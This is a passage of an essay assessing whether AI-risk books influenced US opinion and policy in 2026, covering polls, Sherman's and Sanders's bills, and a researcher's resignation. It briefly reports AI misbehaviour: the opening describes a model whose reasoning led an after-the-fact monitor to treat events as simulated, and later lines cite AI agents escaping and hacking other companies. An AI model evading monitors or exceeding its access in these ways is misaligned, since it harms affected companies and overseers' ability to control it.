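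Monitoring gave mixed results too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour and can block it. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. This fits Collier's expectation that gradual progress gives people several chances to fix mistakes. But the company's tests before release hadn't shown how severe the problem was. Before the incidents, it had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was a simulation.

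## Have the books changed opinion or policy?

The books' effect is hard to judge because the incidents of 2026 gave people plenty of other reasons to become more worried. Politicians have certainly used *If Anyone Builds It*, but there is much less evidence that it changed their minds or the public's.

### The book in Congress

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy of the book at a hearing in January 2026. According to MIRI, he cited it again in late February when he announced a bill on keeping AI controllable. In June he told graduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to look at the book's title.

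But Sherman's concern predates the book. In the speech, printed in *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (Rep. Brad Sherman's office, 2026), he reminded the graduates that he had told the class of 2005 that engineers were about three decades from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people. His remedy also differs from the book's. He thinks a pause is unlikely and wants to fund research on a "small box on top of the big box", a monitor that would stop an AI from developing ambition or a survival instinct. Four days later he offered a still milder proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026). It was a "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force, that the government should work with AI companies on such research.

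Sherman also told the graduates that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a self-aware AI to find humanity "annoying and threatening". The book's argument doesn't depend on the AI being self-aware or annoyed, and Sherman seems to have drawn more on the title than on the argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares more plausibly influenced Senator Bernie Sanders. By March 2026 they and other researchers had briefed him, and he released a video of the meeting. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

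The bill's wording may come partly from MIRI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways, one of which covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". MIRI's draft treaty had defined it as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Someone in Sanders's office may have read the draft, or both groups may have wanted a definition that didn't depend on test scores.

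The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, doesn't mention the book. It cites the summer's escapes by AI agents and old promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous. Sanders had used similar evidence in an August letter to the heads of those companies, published in Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). In April he had pointed to the 2023 extinction statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. So he had heard the authors' case, but from many other people as well.

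At the end of 2025, MIRI wrote that several members of Congress had said the book had "a valuable impact on their thinking". MIRI didn't name them and was asking for donations in the same post, and politicians tend to be polite to authors they meet. MIRI also said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence and that it didn't know how much action would follow.

Any policy is even harder to trace to *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman went to the White House in July 2023, but as the head of Inflection and two months before the book came out.

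### Did public opinion move?

YouGov has the most useful polls because it has repeatedly asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, soon after the open letter and Yudkowsky's *Time* essay, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% of 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% of 1,110 adults in late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs). It rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% of 1,112 adults in June (YouGov, 2025). So concern was already rising three months before *If Anyone Builds It* came out, and had only returned to its level of late 2023.

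In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the figure for conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. MIRI had promoted the book to both groups, on Steve Bannon's podcast as well as Ezra Klein's. If the book had changed opinion much, concern should have risen among conservatives too, unless nearly all the people it persuaded were liberals.

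Broader questions about AI changed little between the last poll before the book and the first one after it.

| Question put to American adults | Before the book | After the book |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on society be negative? (YouGov) | 47% in June 2025 | 46% in March–April 2026 |
| Are you more concerned than excited about AI in daily life? (Pew) | 50% in 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Is the government failing to do enough to regulate AI? (Quinnipiac) | 69% in April 2025 | 74% in March 2026 |

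The later figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and YouGov (2026), which surveyed 1,099 people. In Pew's series, the only big jump was from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a similar jump in Britain, where the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points in 2023.

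But polls couldn't have detected a modest success, so flat results don't show that the book failed. There are roughly 267 million American adults, so one percentage point is about 2.7 million people. Even if the book newly alarmed 100,000 readers, the share of alarmed adults would rise by only 0.04 points. Any visible effect would have to come from people who heard about the book in interviews, videos or speeches. If those persuaded a million adults, the share would rise by about 0.4 points. A pollster would have to survey around 240,000 people before the book and another 240,000 after it to detect that reliably.

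There are even fewer earlier figures on whether people want to halt superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, said its own poll was the first large public one on the subject that it knew of. Answers also depend heavily on the options offered. In September 2026 more than two-thirds of voters agreed with the Sanders and Casar proposal, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options that month, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In June, most of the 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred safety measures to a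 ban.

Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. That is much higher than any of YouGov's figures, but the wording may explain part of the gap, since something can threaten human survival without ending the human race.

Concern doesn't necessarily affect how people vote, either. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Lakshya Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

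### Do warnings about catastrophe change minds?

Experiments are better than polls for answering this question, because researchers decide at random who sees a warning. In 2025 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published three such experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with 10,800 participants. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

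The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which participants in general worried about much more. This is good evidence against critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI already does, though it doesn't show whether such talk distracts legislators or journalists, who have limited time. Reading a few headlines is also very different from reading a book, and a change in someone's answers minutes later may not last.

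### Jacob Coxon and the summer of 2026

In early September 2026 Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence.

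Politicians responded much faster than they had to the book. Within about two days, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Lichtenberg points out that Coxon's argument wasn't new. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, his post got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his warning got about a million views. Lichtenberg thinks the difference in attention was mostly due to timing, because by September many Americans were already angry about data centres. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True and false claims can spread this way equally easily,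 so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he is right.

In an interview carried by Twin Cities PBS, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar gave two further reasons. Coxon was leaving the industry, so he no longer had a stake in it, and several AI systems had just hacked other companies. Yudkowsky and Soares had no such incidents to cite in September 2025.

Other influences pushed opinion in the same direction that year. *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas in March. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced online creators on condition that 60% of what they made during it was about AI's impact on society. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of pacing development, and in September the heads of the biggest companies endorsed going slower.

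Sanders announced his ban a few days before Coxon's post, so the post can't have prompted it. The hacking incidents could have, since he cited them, but he was already holding events about extinction in April.

Some of these causes are also linked to MIRI. Yudkowsky appears in *The AI Doc*, and Hubinger worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic. MIRI may well have affected the 2026 debate more through the people it had influenced over twenty years than through readers of its book.

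### Where policy stands in December 2026

No government has adopted the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for, and Congress hasn't passed the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed. Governments and companies have taken smaller steps. According to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September, and six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in October. In November, the midterm elections favoured candidates who support regulating AI.

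Some of the bills in Congress assume that AI will keep advancing. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring kill switches for powerful systems and giving the government clear authority to shut down rogue models. Moran said in the announcement from Lieu's office that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". Like Sherman, Moran was interested in the subject before the book came out. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him telling a June 2025 hearing that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development.

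### How could anyone tell what the book did?

MIRI could have inexpensively tested whether a book changes opinion when it offered 1,000 free e-books in September 2026. If 2,000 people had asked for one, MIRI could have chosen the recipients by lottery and surveyed both groups a few months later. Both would have seen the same news about Coxon and the hacking, so any difference beyond chance would have come from the offer of the book. With 1,000 people in each group, the survey could have reliably detected a difference of about six percentage points. The result would apply only to people interested enough to ask for a copy, but they are the people who read such books.

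The translations offered another chance to test for an effect on opinion, because the Dutch, Brazilian and Japanese editions had release dates between 24 March and 22 April 2026. A pollster could have asked the same question before and after each date, both in those countries and in others without an edition. An ordinary poll would still miss a small effect.

An effect on policy might be easier to prove, because a few people can change policy and they leave records. The best evidence would be that a legislator who had opposed or ignored limits on AI read the book and then changed a vote or a bill before summer 2026. Drafts and staff emails could show whether the book came first. The unnamed members of Congress who praised the book to MIRI are the obvious people to ask, because they did so in 2025, before the hacking incidents, the documentary and Coxon's resignation.
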